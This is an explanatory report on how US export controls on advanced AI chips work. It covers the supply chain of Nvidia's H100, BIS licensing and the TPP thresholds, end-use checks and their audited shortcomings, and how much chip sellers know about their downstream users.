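# What is known about how chip export controls work: supply chains, company behaviour and substitution

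## What do chip export controls restrict, and what must a regulator know to run them?

Chip export controls are government rules on who abroad may buy advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and later extended the restriction to several dozen other countries. US officials justify the controls on military grounds, saying they expect advanced AI to help China design weapons, modernise its forces and run mass surveillance. American companies design most of these chips, but factories in other countries make them. After a sale, a chip can be resold, moved across a border or used remotely by a customer in another country. Whether the controls work therefore depends on private trade that the US government sees only in part.

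### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because researchers use it as a unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), to add up computing power across different chips. It has also stayed in use for a long time. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on the H100's generation of chips.

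Engineers at Nvidia, a California company, design the H100's circuit with specialised software, most of it from US firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. Each H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *H100*, a hardware page for the University of Tübingen's cluster. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design files to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC builds the circuit on silicon wafers, using machines that come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. At this stage, TSMC holds the chip and Nvidia has an order for it.

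The processor that TSMC cuts from the wafer does the arithmetic. It needs a fast supply of data, so stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), are placed right beside it. An H100 has five of these stacks. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in volume for Nvidia's chips. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a common base. This step, called advanced packaging, also happens mostly in Taiwan. Specialist packaging and testing firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia do similar work for much of the industry.

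Nvidia takes ownership of the finished part and usually sells it to a server maker. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro, typically mount eight H100s in one machine, in plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and South-East Asia. A large cloud company may buy directly from the server maker, while a smaller customer buys through a distributor or reseller, possibly in a third country. The last holder is the data centre operator, which installs the server. By then the chip has had four or five holders in three or more countries. The operator may also rent the server's capacity to another firm, which uses the chip without ever holding it.

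### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and issues licenses for them. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to an item for as long as it exists. They cover its first shipment out of the United States, any later shipment from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), and any change in who holds it or how it is used within one foreign country (a "transfer").

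Before selling, an exporter works out how the EAR classify the product, where it is going and who will receive it. Some combinations need a licence, which is BIS's written permission for the transaction. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or review applications case by case. Just before the latest rule, in November 2026, advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, by the count in *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an article on the site of the legal directory Legal 500. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore treated like its parent in Beijing, provided the seller can find out who the parent is.

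The Entity List is a BIS list of named organisations. Selling them items covered by the EAR requires a licence, which BIS often refuses. The best-known entry is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. The list has covered only the organisations and subsidiaries that BIS names. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the research arm of the US Congress, Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams and technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, so Honor was able to go back to working with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the change within two months, during trade talks with China. The change was expected to return automatically on 10 November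 2026 unless the talks delayed it again, according to a law firm's survey, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Neither tool would have much effect on an H100 if the EAR stopped at the US border, since the chip can go from Taiwan to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rules therefore extend US control to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) explains that each rule covers a specific combination of items, destinations, users or uses, so a product may be under US control when it goes to one customer but not when it goes to another.

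US export controls can apply to goods made abroad. The German engineering group Bosch had two subsidiaries in Germany that produced sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components were direct products of US technology or software. Bosch knew that some of the output was for Huawei. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS therefore held that the German-made goods needed US licences and imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026.

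Many duties in the EAR apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, which covers having reason to know it as well as being aware of it. A seller who ignores obvious warning signs is liable, but one who asked sensible questions and was convincingly lied to may not be.

### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number that works for products from different makers. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines as follows:

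TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. AI models' computation consists mostly of this step. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed printed on a datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

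The H100's datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations per second.

989 × 16 = 15,824

The 8-bit figure gives the same answer apart from rounding (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The 64-bit figure gives only 4,288, which is too low to affect the result. Failing to remove the sparsity doubling incorrectly gives more than 31,000.

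Since October 2023, the most tightly controlled class has included data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in this class if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A second class covers chips somewhat below these thresholds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that BIS added the density test because officials probably worried that buyers could combine many weaker chips, but a TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would also have covered gaming hardware and discontinued products.

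A published formula lets companies design chips that stay below its thresholds. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down H100 made for China, performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 2,368. The second class starts at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's TPP is above 1,600, but it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9 and it falls outside the class.

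TPP excludes memory speed, which matters to buyers because it usually limits a chip's performance when answering users' queries, and the H20 has fast memory. The Institute for Progress also points out that TPP can mislead when comparing chips from different generations. Nvidia's newer B300 scores 60,000 on its 4-bit speed but 40,000 on its 8-bit speed. BIS's formula uses the higher number, although in late 2025 developers were not yet known to use the 4-bit speed for training large models. How much more powerful a B300 is than an H100 therefore depends on what it is used for.

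### The main rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS imposed the first controls aimed at advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China, with new foreign direct product rules to reach chips made abroad.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip thresholds around TPP and performance density and extended the licence requirement to many more countries.
- December 2024: BIS added controls on HBM and on more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List.
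- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it declined to enforce from May, and a separate rule on checks by foundries and packaging firms that stayed in force.
- April 2025: the government required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell the H20 in China, and in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, as Congressional Research Service record.
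- January 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight set out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

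According to another law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November threshold for rented computing power is 12 million TPP. One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers.

### Six things a regulator needs to know

Each of these rules assumes that somebody can establish certain facts. There are six.

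1. Where the chips are. A licence authorises delivery to a particular place and user, and diversion is the movement of a controlled item to some other place or user. BIS cannot detect diversion unless it, or someone who will tell it, knows where the item went.

2. Who uses them. The owner of a server and its user can be different companies in different countries. Remote access, meaning use of a chip in someone else's data centre over a network, leaves no customs record because nothing crosses a border.

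3. How many are in stock. A buyer with a year's reserve will not feel a new restriction for a year. This concern shaped the first rule: BIS defended bringing it in quickly on the ground that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts.

4. What China can make. If Chinese factories can produce plenty of good AI chips, a ban on imports costs China little. If they cannot, then the machines and memory those factories lack become the more important things to control.

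5. What else can replace a restricted product. The substitute might be another country's product, a domestic chip, rented computing power or more efficient software. The EAR already make this question part of some licensing decisions, since they provide for case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign item performs the same function.

6. How companies will react. After the October 2022 rule Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800 and H800. BIS controlled those a year later, and the H20 followed. A regulator who writes a threshold is also writing a specification for the next product.

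The six differ in who could supply the answer. Some of the facts are in company files that the regulator does not have. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped to American customers, and a data centre knows which tenants rent its machines. The January 2026 rule requires anyone applying to sell to China under the new policy to disclose both the shipment count and a list of remote users in China and seven other places. In one enforcement case, the American software firm Cadence sold chip-design tools to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" the customer's identity, and Miller & Chevalier note that some exports to an associated organisation took place after Cadence's lawyers had spotted the connection.

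Companies also hold facts that they have no reason to share with Washington. SMIC, China's largest foundry, knows what share of its advanced chips come out working, and Huawei knows how much HBM it has in stock. BIS can require disclosure as a condition of a licence, but it cannot use this to get information from a company that is not applying for one.

Other facts are not known to anyone. No one knows the total number of smuggled chips, because each smuggler knows only about his own shipments. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have made by now if the United States had never restricted sales. A company may not know how it will respond to a rule until it has read the text. More reporting would narrow some of these gaps, but regulators have to fill them with estimates, and it is useful to ask how wide the range of each estimate is.

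US law requires BIS to withhold certain licensing information from the public unless it finds that release is in the national interest, so outside researchers may be estimating something that BIS already knows. But one company or trade group commenting on the October 2022 rule told BIS that there was much about commercial supply chains and technology that the government did not fully understand, and urged it to consult industry before publishing rules. BIS replied that national security had required speed, and did not dispute the claim about the government's understanding.

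## What can the export authority see in its own records and inspections?

BIS has five main ways of learning where controlled goods go. Companies apply for licences, and exporters file details of shipments that leave the United States. Some sellers notify BIS before they use an exemption from licensing. US officials visit buyers abroad, and other agencies and governments pass on what they know. Most of this information starts with a company's own statement about what it is selling and to whom.

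How much BIS sees depends largely on the route a product takes. Suppose a company in California builds a server with eight H100s and ships it to a customer in a country where no licence is required. The exporter files a record with the US government before the server leaves. If a Taiwanese manufacturer instead builds the same server from chips made in Taiwan and ships it directly to that customer, the EAR can cover it just as fully through the foreign direct product rules. But the manufacturer doesn't need a licence or have to make a US export filing, and the reporting duties that BIS added in 2025 and 2026 apply only to certain sellers. If the customer then resells either server to another company in the same country, that sale creates no US record.

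### Licence applications

A seller that needs a licence applies before the sale, naming the product, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. Foreign sellers have the same duty, so a Taiwanese firm that wants to send a controlled chip to China should also appear in these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 (the year to September 2025) gives a total of about 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025, covering everything BIS licenses, including firearms. A proposed amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the 2024 total at more than 45,000 applications, worth over $500 billion. If the two totals count the same thing, the number fell by about a third in a year.

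Licensing gives BIS a nearly complete list of lawful sales of the most restricted chips. Any lawful sale of Nvidia's H200 to China, for example, needs a licence. In February 2026 David Peters, the assistant secretary who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS is much less able to count H200s that reached China unlawfully. At the same hearing, Peters confirmed that chips were being smuggled, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*.

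A licence does not prove that the goods were shipped, or that they stayed where they arrived. Applications also leave out sales that needed no licence. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence, so BIS had no applications from which to count those sales. The same was true of much of the equipment and supplies going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China, until BIS withdrew their exemption in 2025. When a licence requirement is relaxed, BIS loses this source of information. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, criticised a change that gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, licence-free access to advanced chips. BIS no longer receives an application for each of those sales.

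The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS and each make their own recommendation, but they do not all see the same file. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit arm of Congress, explains that BIS processes applications in one unclassified system, sends them to the other departments through a classified one, and keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website. Only some staff at Defense and Energy have access to that website. Energy officials told GAO they do not always know when a background report exists. Officials at the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more information.

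GAO also found that BIS had removed licence conditions without consulting the departments that had asked for them. Defense officials identified seven such licences, for users in China, India, Singapore and elsewhere. BIS said it had eventually imposed the conditions on two of them, and that the conditions on the other five were redundant or did not apply. Conditions affect what BIS can learn later because they can limit where an item goes and give inspectors something specific to verify. The Commerce Department accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including one to give reviewers access to all relevant information.

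### US export filings

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight agent files an electronic record. It lists the sender, the foreign recipient, a customs product code, the quantity and the value. For controlled goods, it also gives the export-control classification and the licence or exemption the exporter is relying on. Shipments worth less than $2,500 are often exempt from this filing, but most controlled goods going to China are not.

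These filings are useful because they arrive while the goods can still be stopped. In 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said screening had let the agency prevent 145 shipments to Russia since that February, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Russia Export Restrictions Being Actively Enforced, BIS Official Says*. BIS reports that in fiscal 2025 it detained 705 shipments and made or took part in 232 seizures.

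These records depend on what the filer declares. A smuggler can describe the goods as something else, or name a real company that plans to pass them on. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. In such a scheme, a filing can correctly name the first destination without showing BIS the second.

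Goods that never enter the United States are a larger gap in the authority's records, and trade data give a rough sense of its size. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks three customs categories that include servers, graphics processors and their parts. In the four quarters to mid-2025, between 41% and 65% of Taiwan's exports in these categories went outside the United States. Many of those goods were ordinary computer equipment that no chip rule restricts, but any AI servers among them left Taiwan without a US export filing.

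### Why customs codes do not isolate AI chips

Customs records from other countries, such as Taiwan and Malaysia, are hard to use to fill this gap because customs codes and export controls sort products by different properties. Customs officers need to know what kind of thing a product is so they can charge the right duty, while BIS needs to know how powerful it is. A server with eight H100s and a server with no AI chip can fall under the same customs code, and nothing in the code corresponds to TPP. Shearron (2024) notes in *Controls Against Russia and Belarus Strengthened*, a customs broker's guide, that tariff codes usually have no connection to the EAR. The Russia and Belarus rules are an exception, because under them BIS restricts some goods by customs code.

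The customs code for processors, 8542.31, covers both AI chips and other processors. The United States has a more detailed code for graphics processors, but economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that imports recorded under it were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest that most of these chips arrive mounted on cards or inside servers, so importers declare them under other codes.

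Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan agreed fairly closely on the total value of their trade in the three categories, but not on what it consisted of:

| Customs code | Product category | US imports from Taiwan, by US records | Taiwan's exports to the US, by Taiwanese records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including many servers | $8.94 billion | $3.86 billion |
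| 8471.80 | Other computer units | $1.02 billion | $4.63 billion |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | $2.96 billion | $4.79 billion |
| All three | | $12.92 billion | $13.28 billion |

The first row alone shows $5 billion of server imports with no matching exports. Adding the rows together removes most of the discrepancy in this month, but not in every month. In April 2024 Taiwan recorded $5.86 billion of exports to the United States in these categories, while the United States recorded $3.67 billion of imports. Differences in shipping time or routes through third countries may account for some of the gap. None of the gap needs to involve smuggling, which is a reason for caution about mirror statistics for countries such as Malaysia.

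More detailed codes help only up to a point. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis paper, used a language model to decide which ten-digit US codes cover goods for building and running AI infrastructure. The resulting category is useful for studying the AI boom, but it made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, which is far too broad for finding a diverted batch of H100s.

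BIS can avoid much of this problem for exports from the United States, because the filing includes the export-control classification as well as the customs code. It has no US filing for a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia, and the customs code may be the best public clue.

### Notifications under licence exceptions

A licence exception in the EAR lets a seller go ahead without applying for a licence if the sale meets published conditions. In October 2023 BIS created one for some AI chips below the most tightly controlled class and for some powerful gaming chips. For sales to China, the seller had to notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS used that time to decide whether to demand a full application. The notifications gave BIS much of the information an application would have, about sales it might otherwise have missed.

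Many other exceptions require no advance notice. If the goods leave from the United States, the export filing shows which exception the seller used. If they leave from Taiwan or Singapore, the evidence is normally in the buyer's and seller's files. The EAR require companies to keep these records for five years, so BIS can request them if it knows which companies to ask. The seller also decides whether the sale qualifies for an exception. A seller who misclassifies the chip, by mistake or deliberately, may never send a notification. BIS can inspect goods exported under an exception, GAO notes, so a physical check can sometimes reveal problems that don't appear in the paperwork.

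### What happens in an end-use check

End-use checks are the only one of the five sources in which a US official goes to see the goods or the buyer. Officials do a pre-licence check before BIS decides on an application, to test whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification after delivery, to test whether the goods are where they should be.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026), which covers the Russia and Belarus controls, describes how the bureau checks shipments. An analyst in the United States, called an export compliance specialist, searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for a suspicious shipment and proposes a check. If the check is approved, officials arrange a visit with the company or the host government. An export control officer based at a US embassy usually makes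 the visit, though agents sometimes fly in from the United States. The officer writes a report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

There are three possible ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the rules. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as an item that had gone to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access, could not be found at its address, or could not show what had happened to the item. An unverified rating may reflect a shell company or an uncooperative host government, so it does not prove diversion.

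Even a favourable rating has limits. An officer who counts the servers in a data centre confirms only that they were there that day, and the owner could move them the following month. The visit also does little to show who uses them over a network, unless the owner shares its customer records.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025: 1,786 post-shipment verifications and only 54 pre-licence checks. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. According to the findings in the House amendment, there were 11 of these officers in 2025, so they averaged nearly 150 checks each a year, while also travelling across regions that can include many countries. The checks covered all goods under BIS's control, so we cannot tell from the total how many AI chips were inspected.

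### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The most detailed public evidence on checks in China comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). The auditors examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024, and compared them with the number of exports in that period.

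| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Roughly one verification per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 exports |

The ratio of 1 in 14,600 is not the inspection rate for controlled chips. Its denominator comes from raw US export records and covers every kind of export, including food and other goods that BIS would have no reason to inspect. It also leaves out AI chips that went to China from elsewhere in Asia. The rate for controlled chips could be much higher or lower, and the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

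Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system months or years later, including 23 that nobody had carried out. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total. The Inspector General redacted the descriptions of the goods at BIS's request.

In most of the other 76 cases an officer had done the check, but the specialist had yet to rate it and send it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this step after a favourable result and five days after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. Because of the delay, specialists had not opened a preliminary investigation in five cases. In 13 they had not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list, which BIS uses to flag companies for closer scrutiny when they appear in licence applications. BIS added the parties or opened investigations after the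 auditors asked.

BIS managers did not know about the overdue and missing checks until the audit. One supervisor partly blamed the case system, which could not send reminders, so the only way to find a late check was to open the records one by one. BIS had no plans to add reminders because it intended to replace its systems.

In its reply, BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, on supervision and on regular reports to senior officials. It objected to the conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce controls on China, because checks are only one part of enforcement, and it blamed weaknesses inherited from the previous administration. The first objection has some merit, since BIS also investigates, seizes goods and imposes fines. But the Inspector General answered that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that exported items are where they should be. BIS's own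 *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) had called them a "critical element" of its efforts. The audit period began in October 2019, more than a year before the previous administration took office.

The figure of 642 probably overstates how often US officials saw the goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears* reports Axelrod's testimony that Beijing had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, and that BIS had since completed over 90. Yet the audit lists 146 verifications for fiscal 2021 and 2022. Some of these may have been in Hong Kong, and others may be cases that BIS closed as unverified because no visit was possible. It is hard to tell because the public audit does not break the China checks down by rating or separate Hong Kong from the mainland.

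BIS changed its policy on delays in October 2022. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of putting the company on its Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the agency added 63 parties to the list in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule checks in time. The threat seems to have worked, at least at first, since verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. They then fell to 174.

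It is less clear how long Chinese authorities now take to allow a visit. At the February 2026 hearing, members of Congress asked Peters about delays. He replied that he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for extended periods, Mangalorean reported, but he agreed that a delay of a year would not be reasonable. His answer would be more convincing if BIS published the dates when it requested and carried out each check. Another reason for caution is that the June audit found managers had not been tracking overdue checks.

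### How BIS chooses what to inspect

With so few checks, it matters a lot which shipments are chosen. The May audit examined how shipments were chosen for checks for Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The audit is also relevant to chips, because the same office uses the same case system to select checks for China.

BIS issues guidelines each year on which shipments to target. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who choose the shipments. Most did not mention using the guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched for shipments up to a year old, another for shipments up to five years old. None had done a risk assessment for their region or kept records of how they made their choices. An audit in 2020 had found similar problems. BIS responded by writing guides, but these explained how to enter data, not how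 to choose a shipment.

The work was largely manual, and a senior BIS official compared it to finding a needle in a haystack. Specialists queried several unconnected systems and looked through millions of shipping records using spreadsheets. Some new staff did not have the clearance to run their own searches, so colleagues gave them spreadsheets to read.

BIS identified 676 of its checks in those two years as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS argued in its reply that a non-favourable rate of almost 20% showed the checks were effective. The rate does suggest that specialists were finding suspicious companies, but only 38 checks, or about 6%, turned up signs of a violation. Neither percentage measures how common diversion was. Specialists each had their own way of picking shipments that looked risky, so the results cannot be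 scaled up to unchecked shipments.

The auditors then reviewed 157 of these checks in detail: all 132 with a non-favourable rating and 25 others. In 111 of the 157, the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's report. Since the sample was mostly problem cases, the share with missing documents may differ for checks in general. The gaps are still troubling, because BIS would most need the evidence in these cases.

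Follow-up was also patchy. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not led to a preliminary investigation. Fifteen parties with unverified checks were missing from the watch list, and another party was added 706 days after BIS closed the case. One company did not answer the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, although shipping records listed it there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

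BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a proposed cost study of automated screening tools because it was already working on such tools, and the auditors accepted that reason. It also refused to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, which the auditors did not accept. BIS said that the right number depends on changing priorities and on where officers can gain access, and that a target would encourage staff to rush. This concern has some merit, since a bureau that counts its checks may end up choosing easy ones, but the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. Without an estimate of how many checks are enough, it is also hard to judge whether the large staff increase BIS is now requesting is too big or too small.

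BIS also complained that the auditors had compared its checks with all US exports, most of which fall outside its authority. The 1 in 14,600 figure for China has the same problem. A better denominator would be the number of shipments of high-risk controlled goods, which BIS could estimate from its own filings for goods leaving the United States.

### Staff and budget

GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but more than half of the 182 new positions went to an office outside export controls, which deals with foreign technology in US supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. The licensing side gained one position, from 217 to 218, although it processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013. Enforcement grew by 44%, from 171 positions to 247, roughly in line with the growth in end-use checks. GAO also reported that BIS had no long-term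 workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016. BIS officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). At the February 2026 hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, said that BIS had been working with 11 officers overseas and outdated computer systems (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*). Peters wrote in a statement for that hearing, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), that resources were "spread thin" and that violators exploit the agency's limited staff. Peters told members that new money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers, and for better monitoring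 of licensed trade.

Some of that money has arrived, with enforcement funding rising from $87 million in fiscal 2025, by Peters's figure, to $122 million in fiscal 2026. In July testimony, the head of BIS asked Congress for $301 million for fiscal 2027 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). This would raise enforcement from 299 positions to 669 and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Members of Congress had cited only 11 officers overseas in February, so either BIS hired quickly or the figure of 25 includes staff other than inspection officers.

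More officers would allow more visits but would not by themselves fix the problems the auditors described, such as the unrecorded choices and the lack of reminders. The rest of the agency may not be growing. Warren says in her letter that the Commerce Department as a whole has lost about 20% of its staff, and asks how many people have left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). She also notes that the average time to process a licence application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. BIS points out that the average was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase came before the present administration took office, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in late 2025.

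### Other agencies, allies and outsiders

Specialists use intelligence reports, among other sources, to choose checks, and other BIS offices sometimes give them the names of companies to look at. The May audit found no written procedure for handling these names. Criminal investigations uncover details that routine filings would not contain, such as messages between the parties, but they generally begin only when someone is already suspicious.

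Foreign governments hold some of the records that BIS lacks. When a server is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, for example, the customs services at both ends have a record of it. Controls on Russia offer a precedent for cooperation. In 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a common list of 38 kinds of goods that Russia wanted for its weapons, and by February 2024 they had extended it to 50. For trade more generally, according to BIS's annual report, several recent trade agreements commit the other country to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement, but allies' rules still differ from American ones, above all on chipmaking equipment. A government has less reason to track a product that it does not restrict.

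Sometimes the tip comes from outside government. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, Huizenga, the Republican who chaired the February 2026 hearing, said that Huawei had obtained enough components from TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its most advanced AI chips. He said the US government learned of it only because a technology blog noticed and told BIS. TSMC made the components in Taiwan, so there was no US export filing to screen, and BIS would have received a licence application only if the seller had known, or admitted, that the customer was Huawei.

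## What do chip companies know about where their products go?

A chip company usually knows a lot about its direct customer but much less about later buyers. It has a contract, a delivery address and payment records for the direct customer, but it mostly knows about later buyers only what that customer chose to pass on. BIS gets most of its information from companies, so it has the same gaps.

### How sellers lose sight of the user

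3DTested, a technology site, describes a typical sequence. Aivres, an American server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. The racks hold 72 chips each, or 2,304 in all. A Chinese AI start-up then rented the computing power, and no step in the sequence required smuggling or lying.

Each party knew something different. TSMC knew it was making processors for Nvidia, but because the processors are identical, it could not tell which would end up in Indonesia. Nvidia knew it had supplied Aivres and, given the size of the order, may well have known about Indosat too. Aivres knew the delivery address, and Indosat knew who its tenant was. Only the tenant knew what it ran on the chips and whether it let anyone else use them.

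Companies further down the supply chain tell their suppliers where chips go only if a contract requires it or someone asks. They have ordinary commercial reasons not to volunteer this information. For example, a distributor that gives its supplier a list of customers makes it easier for the supplier to sell to them directly.

### The knowledge standard in practice

In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren quotes BIS's guidance on the knowledge standard. Under the guidance, sellers should look into "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting a product may be going to the wrong user or place. A seller that cannot explain a red flag and goes ahead anyway risks being treated as having had knowledge. BIS may also impose a heavier penalty on a seller that deliberately ignored one.

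Under this standard, a seller can still benefit from not asking questions. BIS's guidance does not require sellers to check a customer's statements if there are no red flags, and a seller that asks fewer questions will see fewer red flags. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia offers two distributors the same order. The first asks who the tenants will be and discovers that one is a Chinese military contractor. It must refuse the order, seek permission or take a serious legal risk. The second accepts a signed statement about the intended use and makes the sale. If the servers later turn up in China, BIS has to show that the second distributor had reason to know they would, using records that contain very little information.

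A company that ships a controlled chip straight to China cannot avoid a civil penalty by saying it did not know, because BIS can impose one for some unlicensed exports without proving knowledge. Ignorance protects a company most when someone further down the supply chain makes the illegal shipment.

### What companies check, and what they say they cannot

In GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, companies said they had updated their compliance programmes, hired outside lawyers, built new business systems and checked end users more closely. Some had reported their own possible violations, and some had dropped customers they thought might worry BIS. BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying by applying for licences.

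The companies also said the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. Some have thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation. One company with a factory in China had trouble making sure its suppliers understood what they could still send, and its supply chain suffered.

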